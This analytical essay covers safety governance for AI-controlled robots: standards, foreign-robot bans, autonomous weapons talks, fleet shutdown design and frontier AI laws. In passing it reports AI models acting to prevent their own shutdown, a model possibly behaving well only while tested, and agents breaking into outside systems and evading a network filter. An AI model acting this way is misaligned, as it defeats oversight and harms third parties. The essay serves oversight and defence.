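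The ISO is working on a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that fall over if they lose power. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea (*"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*) that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are involved and hope to publish it around May 2028. The experts chose balance as the criterion partly because the industry could not agree on what a humanoid is. A legal ban on "humanoids" would face the same disagreement over the definition.

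Even finished standards don't necessarily limit what a robot can do. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its factory arm had won certification under ISO 10218-1, the main safety standard for industrial robots, although the arm moves at up to 10 metres per second without a fence around it. When its sensors detect people, its control system slows the arm down. This is sensible protection against accidents, but it depends on the sensors and control system still working as they did when the certifier tested them, and a hijacker might alter them.

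Researchers have also concentrated on accidents. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity or standards.

China's six humanoid standards take effect on 1 April 2027, and apart from the speed limit near people, the main published figures are minimums. A humanoid should be able to walk at 1 metre per second or faster on flat ground, pick up rigid objects with one arm at least 90% of the time, and move loads of at least 15 kilograms. E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of one of the standards, told Beijing Daily that the figures are a floor, not a ceiling. Setting minimum capabilities is almost the reverse of least functionality. The standards also encourage common interfaces so that parts makers can supply many companies, which should lower costs but could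 spread a single flaw across more robots.

### US restrictions on foreign robots

The United States has moved faster than Europe or the ISO, but its main restriction applies only to robots made abroad. In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its list of security threats. The FCC must authorise nearly all devices that emit radio signals before companies can sell them. An FCC fact sheet (2026) defines advanced robotic devices as mobile robots, such as humanoids and robot dogs. The legal notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (FCC, 2026), quotes a finding by national security agencies that hostile actors could use such robots to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots".

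The ban covers every foreign country, but The Straits Times' *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots, to protect US AI build-out* reported that officials expected to exempt many suppliers from outside China. The ban applies only to new models, so sellers can keep offering the Unitree robots that the FCC had already authorised unless the commission uses its power to revoke those approvals.

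By late October, at least seven companies had won exemptions, according to two articles by the law firm Steptoe, which advises applicants. *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* describes the first two exemptions, for Husqvarna's robotic lawnmowers and for warehouse robots from the Indian company ANSCER. *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) adds a floor cleaner and several other products. Most of these are specialised machines of the kind RAND would allow with few restrictions.

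It isn't clear that the government chose them for that reason. Applicants have to disclose their owners and supply chains and submit a plan to move production to the United States. A new factory in Ohio would create jobs and make it harder for a foreign government to compel the maker, but would not fix a flaw in the software. An American humanoid with the same strength, hands and compute as a Chinese one faces no equivalent restriction. The ban reduces the risk that China could command a large fleet of robots in the United States, but does little to stop a misaligned AI or a hijacker who finds a flaw in American robots.

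In July 2026, the US House of Representatives passed a defence bill containing a narrower rule, which would stop the military from using Chinese humanoids (Chen, 2026, *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*). VietTimes' *Hạ viện Mỹ thông qua dự luật cấm quân đội sử dụng* reports that the provision also covers Russia and Iran but does not restrict ordinary commercial sales.

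### Armed robots

RAND would allow armed robots for military use, though these would be the most dangerous robots if a hijacker or a leader planning a coup controlled them. The international debate concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. A remotely operated drone isn't autonomous in this sense if a person chooses its targets and decides when to attack. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when.

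The laws of war already apply to these weapons, so armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. States disagree about whether a treaty with specific bans is also necessary.

Countries have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states. The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions require consensus, so a single objection would have been enough to block it. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної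 зброї* (2026) reports that Ukraine, which uses unmanned weapons heavily, was among the countries willing to accept a treaty.

The conference did agree to spend two years developing an "instrument", but left open whether it will be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who called this a "significant achievement" while admitting its limits. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly in October. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest. The General Assembly can act by majority vote, so supporters could try to write a treaty there, but the countries that build the most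 advanced weapons might not join.

A treaty would not bind a rogue AI, but it could help if it led armies to build weapons that physically can't fire without a person's approval. Someone who hijacked 10,000 of these weapons would need many willing operators or a way to forge their approval, and a leader planning a coup would again depend on people who might refuse. A rule in a manual would provide neither protection, because the weapons could still fire without approval.

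National rules don't necessarily go that far. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every strike. A commander could therefore exercise judgment when activating a weapon and leave the choice of individual targets to the machine.

In an open letter in October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other robot makers pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so, and to review customers' plans when possible. No regulator enforces the pledge, and a buyer can attach a gun after the sale. Robbins (2026) testified to Congress in *Robots Made in America* that China's army has used robot dogs in exercises and assault scenarios, but didn't name the maker of the dogs. The Pentagon has since put Unitree on its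 list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, The Straits Times reports. The listing doesn't prove that Unitree broke its pledge, but it shows that outsiders can learn little from the pledge alone.

### What limits would cost, and when to impose them

Vermeer and colleagues find few, if any, broad restrictions that would not hurt the economy, because the features that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. Industry makes this case more strongly. Michael Robbins, who heads a trade association for makers of robots and drones, told Congress that only 8.3% of American manufacturers use robots. He argued that robots improve through use, because every deployment produces data that makers can learn from. If he is right, a country that restricts capable robots loses some of their work now and falls further behind each year. Robbins represents companies that would sell more robots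 under looser rules, but his argument about data is plausible.

People also have to agree that a ban is necessary, which is harder when they benefit from robots every day and the catastrophe has never happened. Negotiators in Geneva have struggled to agree on machines designed to kill, so a worldwide ban on capable household robots would probably be even harder to agree on.

RAND also expects evasion. Criminals could build forbidden robots, and respectable companies could follow the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. For example, if the law banned the sale of humanoids with dexterous hands, one company might sell the body without hands and let another sell hands that fit.

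The last difficulty is inspection, since no agency could examine tens of millions of robots one by one. This problem may be smaller than it sounds. Regulators can approve each model before sale, as the FCC already does for radio equipment, and then check a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the robots breaks the rules, the chance of finding at least one violation in a sample of *n* is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

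If 1% of robots violate a limit, inspecting a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, and the chance is nearly the same whether the fleet has 30,000 robots or 30 million. Sampling works well for motors, hands and chips, which stay the same until someone replaces them, but badly for software, which the maker or a hijacker can change the day after the inspection. It also misses robots that people build in secret.

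RAND responds to these difficulties by arguing that changes are easier to make early. Engineers added network connections to many older industrial systems long after designing them, and those systems have been awkward to secure ever since. Robots that combine physical skill with advanced AI are new enough that makers can change their designs and standards before customers depend on them. This argument is persuasive for humanoids, which are still rare, but less so for cars, drones and vacuum cleaners, which already number in the millions. Acting early also means guessing which designs will matter, and a rule written for today's humanoids could burden safe machines and miss dangerous ones.

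In the RAND paper, Vermeer and colleagues urge governments not to wait for a catastrophe. They offer the Federal Aviation Administration and the Transportation Security Administration as models of the institutions that robots will need, but Congress created both agencies after disasters. It passed the law creating the Federal Aviation Administration in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. It created the Transportation Security Administration two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

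## Off switches, software updates and mixed fleets

Even under strict limits, many robots would be strong or fast enough to hurt someone, so people need a way to stop them. Engineers have good ways to stop a single robot, but stopping millions is harder because a hijacker may control their software, and because a command that halts a whole fleet is useful to attackers too.

### Four ways to stop a robot

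Factory robots usually have a red emergency button that cuts power to the motors or brings them to a controlled stop. The button needs no network, and if it has its own wiring, a hijacker can't disable it through software. But somebody has to reach the button. Nobody can do that on a flying drone, and on a hostile humanoid it means standing within range of the robot's arms. A walking robot may also fall over when it loses power, and could land on the person who stopped it.

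Vermeer and colleagues at RAND suggest that the law could require robots to carry a receiver for a wireless shutdown command. They also suggest an encrypted connection through which an authorised person could steer a robot that is malfunctioning, straying towards a hazard or under a hijacker's control, much as air traffic controllers direct pilots. But steering takes a lot of human attention. If 1% of 10 million robots needed help at once, 1,000 controllers each handling one robot a minute would take 100 minutes to help them all.

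Another option, not on RAND's list, is for each robot to carry a digitally signed permit to operate that expires unless a trusted server renews it. The authorities could then stop a robot by refusing to renew its permit. An attacker who jams the signal can block a shutdown command, but jamming would also block the renewal, so the robot would still stop when its permit expired.

The drawback is that robots keep running until their permits expire. If permits last for a time *T* and robots renew them at evenly spread moments, the share still running at time *t* after renewals end is 1 − *t*/*T*. With 24-hour permits, half the fleet would still be running after 12 hours. One-hour permits would stop every robot within an hour, but a server fault that lasted an hour would also stop them all.

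| Method | Works without a network? | Stops a whole fleet? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the machine | yes | no | somebody has to reach the robot |
| Remote safe shutdown | no | yes | attackers can jam the signal or steal the key |
| Expiring permission | yes | yes, after a delay | a server fault stops every robot |
| Human override | no | only slowly | too few controllers in a large emergency |

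None of these methods works if the software that runs the robot can disable that method. In tests, some AI models have acted to prevent their own shutdown, so the AI that controls a robot should not also control the part that stops it. One way to do this is to have a separate chip control the power to the motors.

### Where a robot should stop

RAND proposes three priorities for a robot that is shutting down, in this order: avoid people, avoid vital infrastructure, and go to a safe area to wait for repair. A robot in a crowded square could stand still until the way is clear. A drone has to come down, and if it can't land safely, it should crash where it won't kill anyone or destroy anything vital.

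A robot needs cameras, navigation software and a working computer to avoid people as it shuts down, but these may be faulty or under a hijacker's control. A simple chip is easier to protect, but it can only cut the power, even if the robot could then fall on someone. As a compromise, the chip could give the main computer a few minutes to park the robot before cutting the power. A hijacker could use those minutes too, and they might be long enough for an attack with a drone carrying explosives.

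Stopping on the spot can be dangerous even without a hijacker. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu halted in traffic in Wuhan. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Police reported no injuries. Local media said some people were stuck for nearly two hours, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

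The police did not explain the fault. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, a July 2026 column on the Chinese news site iFeng, claims that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a rule to stop where they were, and that several other cars ran into them. If so, the cars followed a safety rule that was badly wrong for a ring road. The column adds that the final draft of a Chinese national standard would require driverless systems to cope with a lost connection without relying on remote staff. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reports that China suspended its authorisation of robotaxis for several months after the Wuhan failure and restored it in July.

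### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars, which are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer.

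Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up parking the cars or recalling them to depots. The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops. Waymo points out that some of the stops were ordinary traffic delays.

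The city's account is less reassuring. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency admits that its records are not designed to measure the effect of driverless cars, and that this effect is hard to separate from that of the power cut.

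A power cut, not an attack, led many of the cars to request help within the same few hours, and there weren't enough people to answer. A mass shutdown could cause the same problem if many robots needed help finding somewhere to stop. Stanford CIS noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an operator might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if its software treats each car separately. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen.

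### Radio links and updates

Cutting a robot's wireless links protects it from remote hijackers, but it also stops anyone from shutting it down remotely. RAND's proposed ban on wireless reception therefore allows exceptions, which could leave a mobile robot with an encrypted channel for a human controller, a shutdown receiver and another receiver for keep-out signals. Attackers could get in through any of these if its software has a flaw, as Unitree's Bluetooth did.

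One way to reduce this conflict is to limit what a message can do. If a shutdown receiver accepts only a signed command to stop, an attacker who steals the key can halt the robots but can't steer them into a port or load new software. An outage is usually much better than an attack, but it can still be very harmful if hospitals and power stations depend on the machines.

The American security company CrowdStrike accidentally caused such an outage on 19 July 2024, when it released a faulty configuration file for the software that protects its customers' Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a bug in the program that checks such files let it through, and computers that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected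 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

Recovery took much longer. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online ten days later, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Technicians had to repair many computers by hand because a machine that crashes whenever it starts can't easily download a fix. Restarting millions of robots could be harder because somebody would have to find them first.

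RAND would allow software updates only while a robot is at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. Robots would get both regular and urgent updates when they charge. The restriction would prevent a faulty update from disrupting a robot in the middle of a task, and make it harder for a stranger to insert malicious software into an update. However, a robot that charges once a day might wait a day for an urgent repair, and a hijacker could block updates by keeping a robot away from the station.

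The rule also wouldn't protect a fleet from its own supplier. CrowdStrike's faulty file came from the authorised source, and a charging station would install a faulty or malicious update from the maker like any other. Releasing updates in stages would help more. CrowdStrike already did this for its main software, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It didn't stage the faster threat updates, which included the faulty file, but promised to start.

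If a maker updates 1% of 10 million robots and then waits a day, a faulty update can disable at most 100,000 of them before anyone notices. But if the update fixes a security flaw, the other 9.9 million robots stay exposed for that day, and attackers could study the update to learn what the flaw is.

### When 99.9% is not enough

Suppose that a government orders 10 million robots to shut down and the command works on 99.9% of them. The number that keep running is

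$$10{,}000{,}000 \times (1 - 0.999) = 10{,}000$$

Ten thousand machines is about twelve times as many as Waymo had in the area of the power cut. How dangerous they are depends on why they didn't stop. If their receivers failed at random, most of the 10,000 might be harmless household robots, but if a hijacker disabled the receivers, all of them could be hostile, and they might be the same model in the same city.

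A second way of stopping robots would help, as long as it doesn't fail for the same reasons. Let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be the failure rates of two methods, and let *c* be the share of the first method's failures that have a cause which also defeats the second. Then the number of robots still running is

$$R = N \times \left[c f_1 + (1-c) f_1 f_2\right]$$

If two shutdown methods each fail on 0.1% of 10 million robots, only 10 robots keep running when the failures are independent. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, about 1,000 keep running. An expiring permit therefore adds little to a remote shutdown command if the same chip handles both. Pairing the command with something physically separate, such as cutting off the charging stations, would work better, though more slowly.

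A regulator would also need evidence that the shutdown rate is 99.9%. Testing 3,000 randomly chosen robots with no failures would give about 95% confidence that the rate is at least that high. But the tests would use robots that nobody had hijacked, so the rate in an attack could be much lower.

Responders would then have to find the robots that hadn't stopped. RAND's proposed status beacon would help by broadcasting each robot's location and condition to nearby people, other robots and authorised control systems. Warehouse robots might use lights and sounds, while cars and drones could use radio. DJI points out that American rules already require drones to broadcast the equivalent of a licence plate. A hijacked robot could falsely broadcast that it is harmless, so that signal would be weak evidence unless a separate chip produced it. Responders would also have good reason to suspect a moving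 robot that sent no signal.

### Who should hold the keys

RAND would give access to an "authorized human controller" but doesn't say who that should be. The maker knows how to stop a fleet safely, but may be slow to act or may be the attacker. A government can act in the public interest, but a leader planning a coup could stop everyone else's robots and leave the state's own running.

In California, local emergency officials can declare a zone off limits to driverless vehicles, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets out of it (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies must also answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds and give them access to manual controls. These emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

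The time limits would have been useful during the power cut. According to SFMTA, the city first told driverless car companies to avoid the area around one fire at 5:32 p.m., and 21 minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold, trying to get a Waymo car removed from a street it had blocked. But the Californian arrangement works only while the company controls its cars and is willing to cooperate. The threat of losing an operating permit wouldn't deter a misaligned AI in charge of the fleet.

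Several bodies could instead share control, so that a shutdown needs approval from any three of five. Suppose each body has a 1% chance of having its key stolen in a given year and a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. If one body held the only key, the risk of a false shutdown would be 1% a year, and the risk of a failed shutdown in an emergency would be 10%. With three of five, the chance that thieves obtain enough keys falls to about one in 100,000 a year, and the chance that too few holders respond falls to about 0.9%.

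These figures assume that the approving bodies fail independently, which they might not if they bought the same security software. Collecting approvals also takes time. It would make sense to require fewer approvals to stop robots in one district than in a whole country, because a mistaken local shutdown would do less harm. Officials rehearsing their response to a robot attack have wanted targeted shutdowns.

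Imported robots are harder to control. A government could require that foreign makers' robots accept shutdown commands from domestic key-holders, but the maker would still write the software meant to carry out those commands and could change it after any test. A receiver from another supplier that could cut power to the motors directly would be easier to trust. Owners can also prepare without the maker's help. Recorded Future advises companies to keep robots on separate parts of their networks and to plan for "emergency robot removal".

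Even a well-meaning maker can remove a safety feature from machines it has already sold. In 2013, the drone maker DJI introduced software limits to help keep its drones away from places such as airports and prisons. Regulators never required these limits, and in January 2025 an update to DJI's American flight apps replaced the no-fly zones with warnings that pilots can override (DJI, 2025).

DJI argues that pilots are responsible for where they fly, and that a similar change in Europe produced no evidence of increased risk. It adds that pilots with official approval still had to wait for DJI to unlock their drones, which could delay public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. These arguments are reasonable, and a shutdown system that is too strict could cause similar delays. But a government that wants to rely on a shutdown feature has to require it by law and check that it still works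 after each update.

These measures also raise strong civil-rights objections. Officials with a shutdown key could stop a protester's car, a journalist's drone or the robot that lifts a disabled person out of bed. Status beacons on cars would reveal where people go. Police can already stop cars, but only one at a time, whereas a remote command could affect thousands of people before any judge had heard the case.

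A law could reduce these risks by making shutdown orders public, having them expire automatically and requiring a court to review them soon after they are issued. It could also exempt medical robots, but then hijackers would have a good reason to look for flaws in the robots that officials are not allowed to shut down.

### Mixed fleets

A country or company can also limit the damage by buying robots from several suppliers, so that a common-mode failure reaches only some of them. Suppose that *k* suppliers each provide an equal share of *N* robots, and that each supplier's robots have an independent chance *p* of a mass hijacking in a given year. The chance of at least one mass hijacking is

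$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

and the expected number of hijacked robots is *Np*, however many suppliers there are. The table uses 10 million robots and a 1% chance for each supplier.

| | One supplier | Five suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one mass hijacking in a year | 1% | 4.9% |
| Robots hijacked if one supplier's fleet falls | 10 million | 2 million |
| Chance that all 10 million fall | 1% | one in 10 billion |
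| Average number hijacked per year | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Mixing suppliers therefore makes a mass hijacking more likely, but also smaller. Whether this helps depends on how many robots an attacker needs. If two million are enough to overwhelm the emergency services, having five suppliers makes that almost five times as likely. If it takes most of the 10 million, mixing almost eliminates the risk. A mixed fleet would probably protect a whole country much better than it would protect a single port, where a few thousand robots might be enough.

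The 1% figure might also rise, because each of the five suppliers would have its own software to secure, and smaller companies may have fewer people to find and fix flaws. If the chance for each supplier doubled to 2%, the chance of at least one mass hijacking would be 9.6%. Owners would also have to install five sets of updates, stock more kinds of spare parts and train technicians on every model.

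Robots from different brands may run the same software. The CrowdStrike update crashed computers from many manufacturers because they all ran Windows and the same security program. CrowdStrike reports that the update did not affect Mac and Linux computers, so differences between operating systems did limit the damage. Robot buyers would have to check who supplies the chips, operating system, AI model and cloud service, as well as the brand.

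A mixed fleet also makes a shutdown less disruptive. A hospital that gets all its robots from one maker loses all of them when officials shut that maker's fleet down. With robots from two makers, it could keep half of them working. But officials would then need a shutdown command that works on every brand. If every maker installed the same receiver for that command, a flaw in it could expose the whole fleet at once.

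## Regulating the AI systems that could direct robots

Weak motors and shutdown receivers limit the harm an AI can do once it controls robots. Governments can also act earlier, by regulating the companies that train the AI. Such regulation mainly addresses the risk of a misaligned AI that already runs many robots. It does less to stop hijackers, who can exploit an ordinary software flaw without advanced AI, and very little to stop leaders who turn their own robots on the public.

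### How a rule could stop a dangerous model

Under most proposals, a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or evading human control, and compares the results with thresholds it set beforehand. If the model crosses a threshold, the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. Outside auditors check that the developer did what it promised, and somebody has the authority to halt training or release if it didn't.

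The developer also has to protect the model's weights, the numbers learned during training that determine how the model behaves. Otherwise a thief could run a copy of a misaligned model where the original operator couldn't cut its link to robots. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Tests are the weakest part of this sequence, because they can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the model then runs a million robots that each do ten tasks a day, it will do something dangerous about 100 times a day. A misaligned model might also recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

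Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that methods based on a model's capabilities are not yet mature enough for systematic governance. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, would add limits on where companies use a model, what actions it can take and what it has permission to do. A model that schedules delivery robots might be allowed to assign routes but not to install software or switch off obstacle detection. These limits are useful even if nobody knows how capable the model is. But Apollo expects economic and strategic pressure to weaken them, since owners gain by giving AI more access.

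### What binds developers in late 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and secure it. A code of practice explains how to comply and lists loss of control among the risks developers must assess. Developers who sign the code promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act also binds companies that don't sign.

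The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Amendments in July postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, but those for general-purpose models already apply.

In the United States, the binding rules come from states. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a safety framework that covers thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased weights. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions and imposes most of the same duties. All three states'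 laws also require developers to report serious incidents.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Models or companies covered | Mandatory outside audit? | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | applies to general-purpose models | above 10²⁵ operations, for the strictest duties | no yearly compliance audit | recall, or fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| California SB 53 | in force since January | above 10²⁶ operations | no | fines of up to $1 million |
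| New York RAISE Act | starts 1 January 2027 | above 10²⁶ operations | no | fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | starts in 2027, with main duties in 2028 | above 10²⁶ operations | yes, every year | fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | signed 29 September | six companies | promised, not enforceable | none |

New York has been preparing to enforce its law. On 10 November, it opened the portal where large developers must register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). It also opened a research centre in Binghamton that will independently evaluate advanced systems and help officials review companies' frameworks. A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

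Illinois goes furthest on audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety. The law also requires publication of the auditor's report and checks for conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But the audit covers whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls, so a developer could pass by following a weak framework that it wrote itself.

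None of the three state laws seems to let officials block a model just because it is dangerous. The version of New York's bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). The final law instead forbids large developers to operate in New York without filing a disclosure statement, which lists their owners and contacts and must be renewed every two years.

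The fines are also small. New York's maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold. The EU could fine the same company about €15 million.

Regulation could reasonably start with disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. It adds that such laws hold developers to their own commitments. Published frameworks would at least let outsiders see which companies plan to give their models control of physical machines, but they would not stop a company that openly decided to take the risk.

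### Which of these rules reach AI inside robots

California's definition of an AI model covers systems whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", so putting a model in charge of robots doesn't exempt it. The law addresses incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. To count, an incident must also involve a model that gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or did something without meaningful human oversight that would be a crime such as murder if a person did it. Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* uses the same thresholds for harm.

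RAND's port attack would probably qualify if a misaligned frontier model directed it, but an attack by a hijacker who used simpler software would not. California and New York also exclude risks from lawful federal activity, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems built solely for military use, so these laws offer little protection against a government's own robot army.

Many models small enough to run on a robot also fall below the thresholds. A common estimate of the compute that a developer uses to train a language model is

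$$C \approx 6 \times W \times D$$

where *W* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text and other data, in the training. A model with 7 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes about 6.3 × 10²³ operations. That is about one-sixteenth of the EU's threshold and less than one-hundredth of the American one. With the same data, a model would need about 1.1 trillion weights to reach 10²⁶, and few robots could carry the computers to run it.

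The American laws therefore mostly cover models that run in data centres and command robots over a network. These include the most capable models, but the laws mostly leave out robots that carry their own AI, which are the hardest to cut off. A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one. The small model could inherit some of the large one's faults, but the compute spent on the large one probably wouldn't count towards the small model's total.

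Robot makers that adapt another developer's model have few duties under these laws. If a humanoid company gives a frontier model some extra training, the original developer remains responsible for its own model, but the humanoid company probably hasn't used enough compute to qualify as a frontier developer. The humanoid company would still have to follow the rules for machines, at least in Europe.

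### Use before release and models that anyone can download

A model can do harm before its developer releases it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into another company's systems. A developer could also connect an unreleased model to robots in its own laboratory or warehouse. California and New York require large developers to assess the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developers must also send officials confidential summaries, normally every three months, but a model could change a lot between summaries.

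The public learns less, because a developer has to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a new model, and these laws define "deploy" as making the model available to a third party. A company that trained a frontier model and used it only to run its own robots might never have to publish one. That company could have more robots controlled by one AI than any customer of its competitors has.

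Open-weight models, which anyone can download, cause the opposite problem, because developers lose control of them on release. The laws apply to the company that publishes the weights, and they require large developers to assess the risks first. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards, and neither the company nor a government can recall every copy. A regulator who discovered a dangerous fault could warn robot owners, but someone who wanted a dangerous robot would keep the old version.

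Open-weight models also have safety advantages. Researchers can inspect them without the developer's permission, and a hospital can run its robots without trusting an outside company's servers. A ban would remove these benefits and push robot makers towards a few large AI suppliers, making common-mode failures worse. Restricting open release only for models that cross a dangerous threshold would probably be more sensible, but it would rely even more on the tests being accurate.

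California's legislators admitted that smaller companies' models might become dangerous enough to need further legislation. The state's technology department must recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Lowering the definition's threshold would cover more of the models inside robots, but it would also cover many university projects and small companies.

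### Federal bills

Congress might authorize the federal government to halt a model, a power the state laws don't provide. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the power would cover internal use, it could extend to a model that directs the developer's own robots.

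A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further by banning the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until Congress created an agency to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include an AI's ability to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents had already broken into secured systems in July, so the definition might cover models that few researchers would call superintelligent.

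The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline that would leave stricter state laws in force. Lau, Frame and colleagues add in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that she may proceed without Obernolte, who hasn't yet agreed to the changes.

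Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but President Trump can veto their bills, and his administration has opposed even modest state laws. In February, the White House called a Utah Republican's AI transparency bill "unfixable", and the bill failed in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### What companies have done voluntarily

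In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. California's law, which was already in force, allows a large developer to weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

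Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless paused some work later that year. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

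OpenAI paused again in September after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. This time the company said it would stop all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Reuters reported that it also shelved the October release of a new model that, in internal tests, had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

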